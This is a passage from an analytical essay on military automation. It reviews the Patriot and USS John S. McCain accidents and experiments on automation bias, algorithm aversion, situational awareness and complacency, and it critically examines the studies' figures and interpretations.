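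Machines can also introduce errors when they store information and pass it on. Manson describes a case in Afghanistan in 2001, when US troops were calling in a strike with a device whose battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own location, and the strike hit the Americans. The new coordinates were valid, and nothing showed that they were no longer the target's. A soldier reading from a notebook might get a digit wrong, but would be very unlikely to read out his own position by accident.

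Data can also become wrong as it ages. The school that a US missile hit in Minab, Iran, in 2026 had once stood inside a military compound, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. When software copies an old record onto a new map, the record gets the same symbol as one that an analyst checked that morning. Unless the software also shows when each record was last checked, the user has no reason to treat the two differently.

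### One fault in every copy

Copies of the same software make the same mistakes, so their errors are more likely to occur together than those of different people. If 100 air-defence crews each face an airliner, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a bomber, five will get it wrong on average, and about 97% of the time fewer than ten will. If all 100 crews instead rely on software that has a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes it misidentify that type of airliner, the average is still five, but the likely outcomes are no errors or 100.

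Real crews' errors are partly correlated, because crews share training and expectations. If *n* crews have the same error rate and the correlation between any two crews' errors is *ρ*, the standard deviation of their total number of errors is √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) times what it would be if they erred independently. For 100 crews, even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation.

Correlated errors also make double-checking less effective. If two independent operators each make a particular mistake 5% of the time, both will make it only 0.25% of the time. A second copy of the same software, given the same data, adds no protection because it will make the same mistake as the first.

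A software fault in the Patriot system contributed to the deaths of 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how a timing error made the system track incoming missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran. The battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks. Any other battery with that software would have had the same problem if its crew had left it running as long. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. If sent out in time, that one correction would have fixed every battery, whereas giving people identical training cannot correct their errors as uniformly.

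### The collision of the *John S. McCain*

Some machines work as their designers intended and still lead people into error. The most thoroughly investigated recent case involves the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, it was overtaking a tanker, the *Alnic MC*, in a busy shipping lane in the Singapore Strait. The destroyer's crew controlled its rudder and engines through touch screens, which let them move steering and throttle control between stations on the bridge. According to the maritime publisher Riviera, they could also do this by accident.

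About an hour before the collision, the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had switched the system to its backup manual mode. According to Ding, Sanchez had got used to this mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials. The backup mode lacked a safeguard against transferring steering control by accident.

While transferring control of the engines, the crew then unknowingly sent the steering to the lee helm, a second station on the bridge, as well. The helmsman's controls stopped working and he thought the ship had lost its steering, although the steering worked throughout. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described what followed in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. The throttles for the two propellers were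 at different settings, so the thrust was uneven. Sailors at a backup steering station also briefly turned the rudder to port. The destroyer swung into the tanker's path, and the ships collided within three minutes. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also faulted the crew for losing awareness of their situation and for not following the emergency drill for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships. But in its detailed findings, which PassageMaker reprinted, the board concluded that the design of the touch screens had also made operator errors more likely and that the written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations.

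Singapore's investigators added that several sailors on watch had come from another warship with a very different steering system, and that nobody had made up for the difference, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

The Navy at first blamed the crew. It dismissed the ship's top officers, and Sanchez pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018. The Navy then surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In August 2019 it announced changes to its destroyers. Professional Mariner reported that mechanical controls would replace the touch screens from summer 2020, while Ding describes the plan as simpler touch screens with physical throttles added.

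### Mistakes made years earlier

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that accidents like this one begin with how armed forces buy software. Under the usual method, called the waterfall model, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users first try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage, before most operators have seen the system.

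He describes three ways this leads to accidents. Designers who rarely meet operators build confusing controls. They also fail to foresee how crews will use the system, as when it ran for long periods at Dhahran. Finally, testers may find a problem too late to fix it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, said of an early Patriot control panel that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

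The *McCain* fits this account well. The Navy's specialists in designing equipment for human use had no part in modernising the ship's navigation system. Operators told the Navy's investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident, and ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to read. Equipment is a more likely cause of errors than the sailors using it when many of them independently find ways around it.

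Training and discipline may well have mattered more than the design. The NTSB included them in its probable cause but listed the touch screens only among its further findings. The system had run for years without a major accident, as gCaptain notes, so other crews had evidently learned to cope with its flaws. The *McCain*'s watch team was acutely fatigued. A crew that knew the system might have found which station had steering control within seconds, and one that followed the emergency drill would have warned the tanker.

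Ding replies that training could not have made up for such poor technical documentation. He adds that researchers who study unusually safe organisations value letting experienced operators depart from procedure, yet here the captain's preference for backup mode removed a safeguard. The first point is strong, but the second is weaker because a captain with better training might have understood the normal mode and used it.

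The evidence from the *McCain* suggests that either better controls or better training could have prevented the collision. But the Navy has to train every new sailor and retrain those who move between ships, while a safeguard in the steering system lasts longer and also protects sailors who are tired or on loan from other ships. It therefore makes sense to fix the design where possible, even if poor training was the larger cause of this accident.

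Ding's argument has less support as a general theory. Three of his four main cases are accidents involving systems that contractors developed in the traditional way. But the US military developed most of its software that way, including many systems that caused no accident. Showing that this method raises the accident rate would require comparing similar systems developed in different ways.

His fourth case is a step in that direction. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house developer, which builds programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The number of flights overloaded the software, and the team fixed it within 12 hours. This is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but weak evidence about accidents, since it covers one 17-day operation and Ding acknowledges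 that a failure there would have had different consequences from one in a weapon.

Faster updates to recognition software carry their own risk, because each retrained version is to some extent a new machine and tests of the old one may no longer apply. Pierson complains that the Pentagon's approval process freezes the software while the enemy adapts, and wants approval to cover continual retraining. Two former heads of operational testing at the Pentagon warned in War on the Rocks in 2025 against fielding software without rigorous testing. A force that retrains its software overnight, as the Americans did for Ukraine, would need tests that it can also rerun overnight, including images from the places where the previous version worked.

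## Do operators trust machine advice too much or too little?

A wrong label or a bad recommendation does harm only if somebody acts on it. Experiments have often found both automation bias (following bad advice) and algorithm aversion (rejecting good advice). Which mistake people make seems to depend mostly on how easily they can check the advice and how sure they are of their own answer.

### When to give way

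Suppose an operator has to classify each aircraft as friendly or hostile and is right with probability *a*. Advisory software is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the software is right and the operator wrong is *q*(1 − *a*), and the chance of the reverse is *a*(1 − *q*). The first is larger whenever *q* > *a*, so an operator with no other information should defer to the software if it is more accurate. If the operator is right 70% of the time and the software 90%, the software is right in 79% of their disagreements.

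An operator who always deferred to that software would still be wrong in 21% of disagreements. That would not be human error, because deferring was the best choice given the information available. Deferring becomes an error when the operator has better evidence within reach, such as a gauge that plainly contradicts the software. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, therefore include contrary evidence in their definition of automation bias. Counting only how often people follow wrong advice can make them look more biased than they are.

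### Following the prompt instead of the gauge

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka gave the details in a report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*

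Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, and pressed the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a prompt six times and gave a wrong prompt another six times.

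The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, the students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

Even so, students with the aid made fewer errors overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses per student, with some entries calculated from Skitka's totals.

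| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where the aid gave no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid gave a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors per student and added about 6. Each failure of the aid added roughly four times as many errors as each correct prompt prevented. At these rates, the aid would have stopped reducing errors overall if it had failed in more than about 20% of events, assuming the students kept using it in the same way. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but in an air-defence post the 11 errors prevented might be slow reports and the 6 added might be missiles fired at friendly aircraft.

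Pilots made the same kind of mistake in simulated flights, described by Aviation Today, in which the cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other signs would show whether there was a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, though they later said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In an earlier simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues recount, three-quarters of the pilots using an automatic checklist followed its instruction to shut down the wrong engine, while a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same error.

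Automation bias also tends to increase when software recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. An operator who reads "unknown aircraft, descending, no radio reply" still has to decide what to do. An operator who reads "engage" can skip that step, and is therefore less likely to question a wrong recommendation than wrong information. An early experiment on software for retargeting Tomahawk missiles also showed potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

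### Why people stop checking

There are two main explanations. The first is that people save effort, because checking five instruments takes time and attention, and a prompt lets them skip it. The second is that people overtrust the machine. They think its judgment is better than their own, so they discount evidence against its advice.

Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to separate weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about it and follow the machine anyway. Designers can put the gauge next to the recommendation, which should help people who would not otherwise have looked at it but will do little for people who have already seen it and decided it must be wrong.

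Skitka's results fit the effort-saving explanation better. Her students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, and they knew that the gauges were always right. Excessive faith in the computer can't easily explain why they followed the aid over the gauges. Some may also have looked at a gauge without taking in what it showed, an effect that other researchers have proposed.

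Strong automation bias does occur elsewhere. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those who trusted the system had substantial evidence that it was wrong, but still believed that hundreds of branch managers were thieves.

Experience does not reliably protect operators from trusting automation too much. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss events the automation had not announced. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) similarly concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency affects experts as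 well as novices, and that practice alone does not cure it.

Working in pairs did not reduce these errors either, at least among the 144 students in Skitka's follow-up study. Adding the word "verify" to every prompt also made no difference. Only explicit training about automation bias helped, and it reduced the number of wrong prompts that students followed but not the number of events they missed.

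### When a better aid is more dangerous

An operator who checks an aid that is wrong one time in ten will soon catch a mistake, but one who checks an aid that is wrong one time in a thousand may find nothing for weeks. Each check that finds nothing makes the next seem less worthwhile, so the operator has stopped checking by the time the aid makes a mistake.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found evidence that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of accuracy, because the more accurate aids were also more consistent. People using an aid that sometimes performs badly are regularly reminded to check it.

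Whether an improved aid leads to more errors in total depends on how much less the operator checks it. If the aid is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the operator catches a share *c* of its mistakes, a mistake gets through in a share *e*(1 − *c*) of cases. In a hypothetical example, an aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the operator catches 70 of those mistakes, so 30 get through. If engineers halve the aid's errors to 50 but the operator relaxes and catches only 10 of them, 40 get through, 10 more than before. If engineers instead cut the errors to 20 and the operator still catches only one in five, 16 get through.

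So lower vigilance is not in itself a reason to prefer a worse machine. But it does mean that if a developer tests the software alone and finds that its error rate has halved, the test does not show that the operator and software together make fewer errors.

### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion often begins when people see a machine make a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people abandoned an algorithm after such a mistake, even though it still outperformed human judgement. One likely reason is that a machine's mistakes are easier to notice than the mistakes it prevents. If software correctly labels 21 airliners and the crew would have mislabelled one of them without it, nothing shows the crew which label prevented a mistake.

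In the Australian experiment, the trainee officers who stopped trusting object labels after the first wrong one may have been showing this kind of aversion. The case of the analysts in Somalia who gave up on Project Maven's flickering labels is less clear, because the early software was poor. Ignoring a bad aid is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability justifies. An observer who does not know how accurate the aid was cannot distinguish calibrated trust from aversion.

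Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that governments have paid much more attention to automation bias than to the opposite error of trusting machines too little. The US-led political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce automation bias. They link this emphasis partly to a general tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. But a crew that ignores correct machine advice can lose its ship after dismissing a warning, or destroy an airliner that the system had labelled civilian.

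Distrust can also spread from one machine to another. In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two simulated drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other, perfectly reliable drone less. Trust may spread in the same way. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita mention a study of drivers who used a capable automated car and then carried their trust in it over to other systems that may have been less capable. An operator whose screen combines the output of several programs may therefore judge them all by one general impression, and so trust some too much and others too little.

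### Silence and alarms

People can also trust the same machine too much in one respect and too little in another. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. One version tended to miss hazards and another to give false alarms. Earlier work had left open whether people reacted more strongly to one kind of error only because it stood out, so the researchers made both kinds equally noticeable.

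Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid was prone to misses or to false alarms, but the effect on behaviour differed. Participants acted on alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied more on its silence when it was prone to false alarms. This is broadly sensible. An aid that often misses but seldom gives false alarms is usually right when it sounds, but its silence is only weak evidence that nothing is there. If an aid sounds at almost everything, its silence is informative and its alarms tell the operator very little.

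The result complicates the choice of a warning threshold. If a designer makes an air-defence warning very sensitive so that it misses no attackers, the crew hear many false alarms, learn to discount them, and may ignore a real attacker that the machine has detected. F-16 pilots reacted in much the same way to their early ground-collision warnings.

It also means that answers to a question such as "how much do you trust this system?" can be a poor guide to how crews will behave. Two crews could give the same answer and respond to an alarm in opposite ways.

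### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject with a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy.

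After five practice rounds with feedback, each respondent completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, respondents gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. It randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

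Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability at 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% at the peak, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. In their view, novices are wary of AI, people with slight knowledge rely on it too much, and experts know its limits.

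The curve shows how often people changed their answers, but changing an answer is right when the advice is correct. A peak in switching could mean more automation bias, less algorithm aversion, or both. Horowitz and Kahn offer some evidence on accuracy. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share who used the AI's advice correctly rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

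Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. Respondents who got every practice aircraft right later changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This difference would be expected if people defer to a more accurate adviser. Most respondents had good reason to be unsure, since on average they got 53% of the practice aircraft right, when guessing would have got 50%.

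### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These percentages appear to be out of all such rounds with AI advice (516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians), including the half or so in which the advice was correct.

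The researchers also estimated how likely participants were to follow wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes towards it. The probability was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). These figures are about twice the raw ones, mainly because they exclude trials where the advice was correct. By both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

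The results on algorithm aversion are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But they counted advice as followed only when a participant switched answers to match it. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", saw the AI agree, and kept the answer was almost certainly counted as rejecting the advice.

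The arithmetic supports this reading. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have had correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 rejections. If those were all real, cadets rejected correct advice 89% of the time. That is implausible, because they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and so would usually have agreed with correct advice. If they were as accurate in these trials as in practice, they had already given the right answer in about 199 of the 258. In the other 59 or so, the AI was correcting a mistake, and the cadets refused the correction in about 30. This estimate is rough, because a small change in the assumed accuracy changes it a lot. Still, the published figures don't show that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that the two groups were equally prone to aversion.

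Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped the cadets follow wrong advice less often, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The matched civilians got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, so most of them had little reason to prefer their own answer. The statistical adjustment includes the practice score, but five rounds measure skill only crudely, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the difference in skill.

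One result suggests that cadets were judging the adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser, whether AI or human, as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is a good habit in real life, but it did not help the cadets in the experiment because advisers were equally likely to be wrong under either description.

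There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to war. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when people had less experience of AI tools. The design could not measure errors of omission, since respondents who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey, and mistakes had no consequences.

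### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image to mark enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot, which had warned participants that it could be wrong, then gave an opinion that was actually random. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

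When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% of the time in the second (423 people). In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72% before hearing from the robot to 54% after it disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Participants mostly carried these changes into their decisions about whether to fire.

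Different ways of counting explain part of the contrast with West Point, but a large gap remains. The 58% and 67% are shares of disagreements, whereas the cadets' 3.9% is a share of all the easier trials with AI advice. For a rough comparison on a similar scale, suppose the cadets were initially right as often as in practice. Wrong advice then contradicted a correct answer in about 199 trials, and the cadets gave way in 20 of those, or 10%. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 35%.

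The rest of the difference probably comes mainly from what people could check. At West Point, the easier pictures contained enough detail to settle the answer. In the drone simulation, the evidence was no longer visible, so participants had only a shaky memory to compare with the robot's opinion. Their initial confidence averaged around 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It averaged about 66 among those who kept their answers after the robot disagreed and about 50 among those who changed them.

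Participants in the second experiment also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, rating it 3.8 out of 5 and themselves 2.9. Deferring to the robot was reasonable given that belief, but their mistake was holding the belief without evidence. They couldn't easily check it, because Holbrook and colleagues never told them whether any answer was right. Their deference is closer to overtrust than the behaviour of Skitka's students, who had perfect gauges in front of them. The robot's human appearance explains little, since participants reversed 65% of their answers even when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box.

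Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting, and their participants were students and online volunteers. However, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that trained military people would have resisted the machine's advice. In this experiment, 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in command-and-control exercises. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice.

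The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant saving the soldiers at the civilians' expense. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The question had no right answer, so the cadets weren't necessarily trusting the assistant too much, and some might have changed their minds without any advice. But they were swayed far more easily than the West Point cadets had been with a picture of an aircraft to look at. This fits the explanation based on checking better than the idea that military training makes people resist advice.

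The human assistant was about as persuasive as the robot in that experiment, with 48% of cadets changing their answers after advice from the human and 49% after advice from the robot. At West Point, too, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. Among Horowitz and Kahn's 9,000 respondents, a well-tested human adviser changed the most minds. Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion, which would remain if a military replaced the software with another analyst.

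## What happens to operators' situational awareness?

In most of the experiments on machine advice, participants answered one question at a time. An operator in an air-defence post first has to notice that there is a question, which means keeping track of a whole area of sky and the machines monitoring it. Psychologists call this situational awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided it into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

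### Losing track

Suppose the radar crew at the air base are following a dozen aircraft. An operator who is busy with one of them may fail to perceive another that has appeared at the edge of the screen. An operator who sees the new aircraft flying steadily along a civil air route may fail to understand what it is and take it for a bomber. An operator who knows it is an airliner may fire at a hostile drone and fail to foresee that the airliner is about to cross the missile's path.

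People can lose one level of situational awareness and keep the level below it. The helmsman of the *John S. McCain* correctly perceived that his controls had stopped working, but the watch team did not understand that the steering had moved to another station. They would not have learned this from a louder alarm about the helm.

Endsley measures situational awareness by freezing a simulation. At a moment the operator cannot predict, the screens go blank and the researcher asks where the contacts are, which are hostile, and which will be within missile range in two minutes. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's record. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is not enough, because an operator who has missed a contact doesn't know there is anything to report. In a hypothetical test, operators place 10 of 12 contacts correctly with a new display and 7 with the old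 one. The new display has improved their perception, but they may be no better at judging which contacts are hostile or predicting which will soon be in range.

Freezing the simulation to question operators interrupts their work and favors those with good memories. An operator who can't recall an aircraft's height may still know exactly which screen shows it. Researchers can instead ask their questions after the exercise, but by then operators know the outcome and may believe they knew it all along.

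### What automation adds to awareness

A pilot with separate radar, infrared and radio-warning displays may see three marks and have to work out whether they are one aircraft or three. Software that fuses the sensor data can show a single symbol. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from Endsley's office, expressed the hope that such software would also show people what the data meant for their mission and what was likely to happen next. Software that did all this would support all three levels of awareness.

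The same report listed lower awareness among the main problems with automation. Both effects are possible because a fused picture is easier to take in when it is right. But if the software merges a friendly and a hostile aircraft into a single symbol, that one mistake makes the pilot wrong at all three levels of awareness and removes the separate marks that might have revealed it.

Automation can also free attention for other work. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested this for the US Navy in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), using a simple flight simulation with 24 young adults. Participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick, watch four gauges for abnormal readings, and pump fuel between tanks. In three of the four groups, software took over one of these tasks for ten minutes at a time. When it handled the joystick or the fuel, participants responded faster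 to abnormal gauges and probably caught more of them. This gain faded with practice. When participants took the automated task back, they did no worse than before.

Operators knew less about what the software was doing. In one experiment, the software occasionally made small lapses, such as letting the target drift. Participants later reported noticing 50% of these lapses when the software was steering, 40% when it was monitoring the gauges and 25% when it was managing the fuel. Each group had only six people, and all of them had other tasks to do while monitoring the software, so the experiment can't show how much the automation contributed to these misses.

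Militaries sometimes want operators to hand a task over to automation and keep monitoring it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from aircraft carriers. They keep their hands off the stick during the catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. According to the flight manual, the pilot should "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. This advice is reasonable for a launch, which is short and unlikely to bore a pilot, but it is much harder to follow over an eight-hour shift at a radar screen.

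### Watching instead of doing

People who have only been watching a task tend to take it over slowly and badly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had participants work on a navigation task with an expert system, which is software that applies a specialist's rules. They varied how much control participants kept. The system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

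Participants with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people had moved from processing information actively to receiving it passively. Somebody who chooses a route has to compare the alternatives and will remember some of them later, while somebody who accepts a route only has to see that there is one. Similarly, in memory experiments, people recall words they produced themselves better than words they only read.

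Two details support this explanation. Navigation was the participants' only task, so no other task was distracting them. The level of automation also did not significantly affect how much work they felt they were doing, so neither overload nor idleness is an obvious cause. Still, an association between low awareness and slow decisions doesn't prove that one caused the other, because somebody who was slow to grasp the task would show both.

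*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a later experiment, compared manual control of a simulated weapon release with two levels of automation. In the partly automated version, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this version than under full automation. The study concluded that performance alone, apart from ethics, is reason enough to leave the final decision to pilots. That goes somewhat beyond the result, since a quick response on a monitoring task doesn't guarantee a correct decision about a target.

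Watching a machine is harder when its state is difficult to see. As Puscas points out, the operator of a remote weapon knows the machine and its surroundings only through an interface, and so cannot learn anything the designer leaves off the screen. A possible example from civil aviation is the Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. Endsley suggests that the crew may have meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet a minute. If so, the autopilot followed its setting, and the aircraft descended about four times as fast as the crew believed, since 3.3 degrees is roughly 800 feet a minute at a typical approach speed.

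### Missing the fault

A clear display helps only if the operator is looking at it. Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a rare event, tends to decline during a long, dull watch, even in people who are trying hard. Complacency, or checking a machine too little, depends more on where people direct their attention.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested complacency in a second experiment for the Navy, with 24 adults and the same three tasks. This time participants always steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the software detected and corrected most of them. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the abnormal gauge and press a key.

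For half the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Both groups began by catching about the same share of the faults the software missed. From the second block on, the group with the changeable software caught significantly more of them, and after the fourth block it was catching over 80%. The other group's detection rate stayed low throughout.

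For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the software off, so participants had to find every fault themselves. Those who had used software with steady reliability improved, but they never caught up with the others. They had apparently learned early on from this steadiness that the gauges needed little attention, and they were slow to unlearn it.

Surprisingly, people whose consistent software missed seven faults in every block were about as inattentive as those whose consistent software missed two, with no significant difference between the groups. The experiment doesn't show that better machines make people more complacent, at least between 56% and 88% reliability. Military systems in service should be far more reliable than that. The researchers suspected that complacency could be a problem at those higher levels too, but they did not test it.

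The participants were inattentive partly because the researchers had told them to focus on steering and fuel, although the researchers had also warned them that the software was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected faults very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Complacency in these experiments therefore seems to have depended on having something else to do. This is a practical problem for armed forces, because a common reason for automating a task is to give the operator other work.

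In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley uses the term "automation conundrum" for a general problem. As engineers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know or be able to take over.

### Eighteen experiments together

Single experiments on this question are small and often disagree. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that statistically combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if the machine did more of the work within a stage of a task, or if it also took on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the data.

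Many of the original papers did not report the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the versions by how automated they were and by how well people performed, then calculated how far the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that performance rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell with every increase, and 0 means that there was no consistent pattern.

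| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |

As the degree of automation (DOA) increases, performance improves while the automation works but suffers more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

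The evidence for better routine performance is by far the strongest. On awareness, five of the 11 experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. One of the gains came from Endsley's own later work with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The meta-analysis also combined different measures of awareness. Some experiments had asked people what they knew. In others, the meta-analysis counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of low awareness, which makes low awareness a less informative explanation of those errors. Because the method uses ranks, a correlation of −0.34 shows that recovery tended to get worse, but not whether it took people one second longer or thirty.

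Onnasch and colleagues also found that the harm sets in when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. In the radar post, that is the step from software that labels an aircraft "probably hostile" to software that recommends firing at it. In the six experiments that compared systems before and after this step, the average correlation between the degree of automation and recovery after a breakdown was −0.90. The explanation is much the same as Endsley and Kiris's: an operator who still has to choose what to do must keep thinking about the situation, and so is readier to carry on alone.

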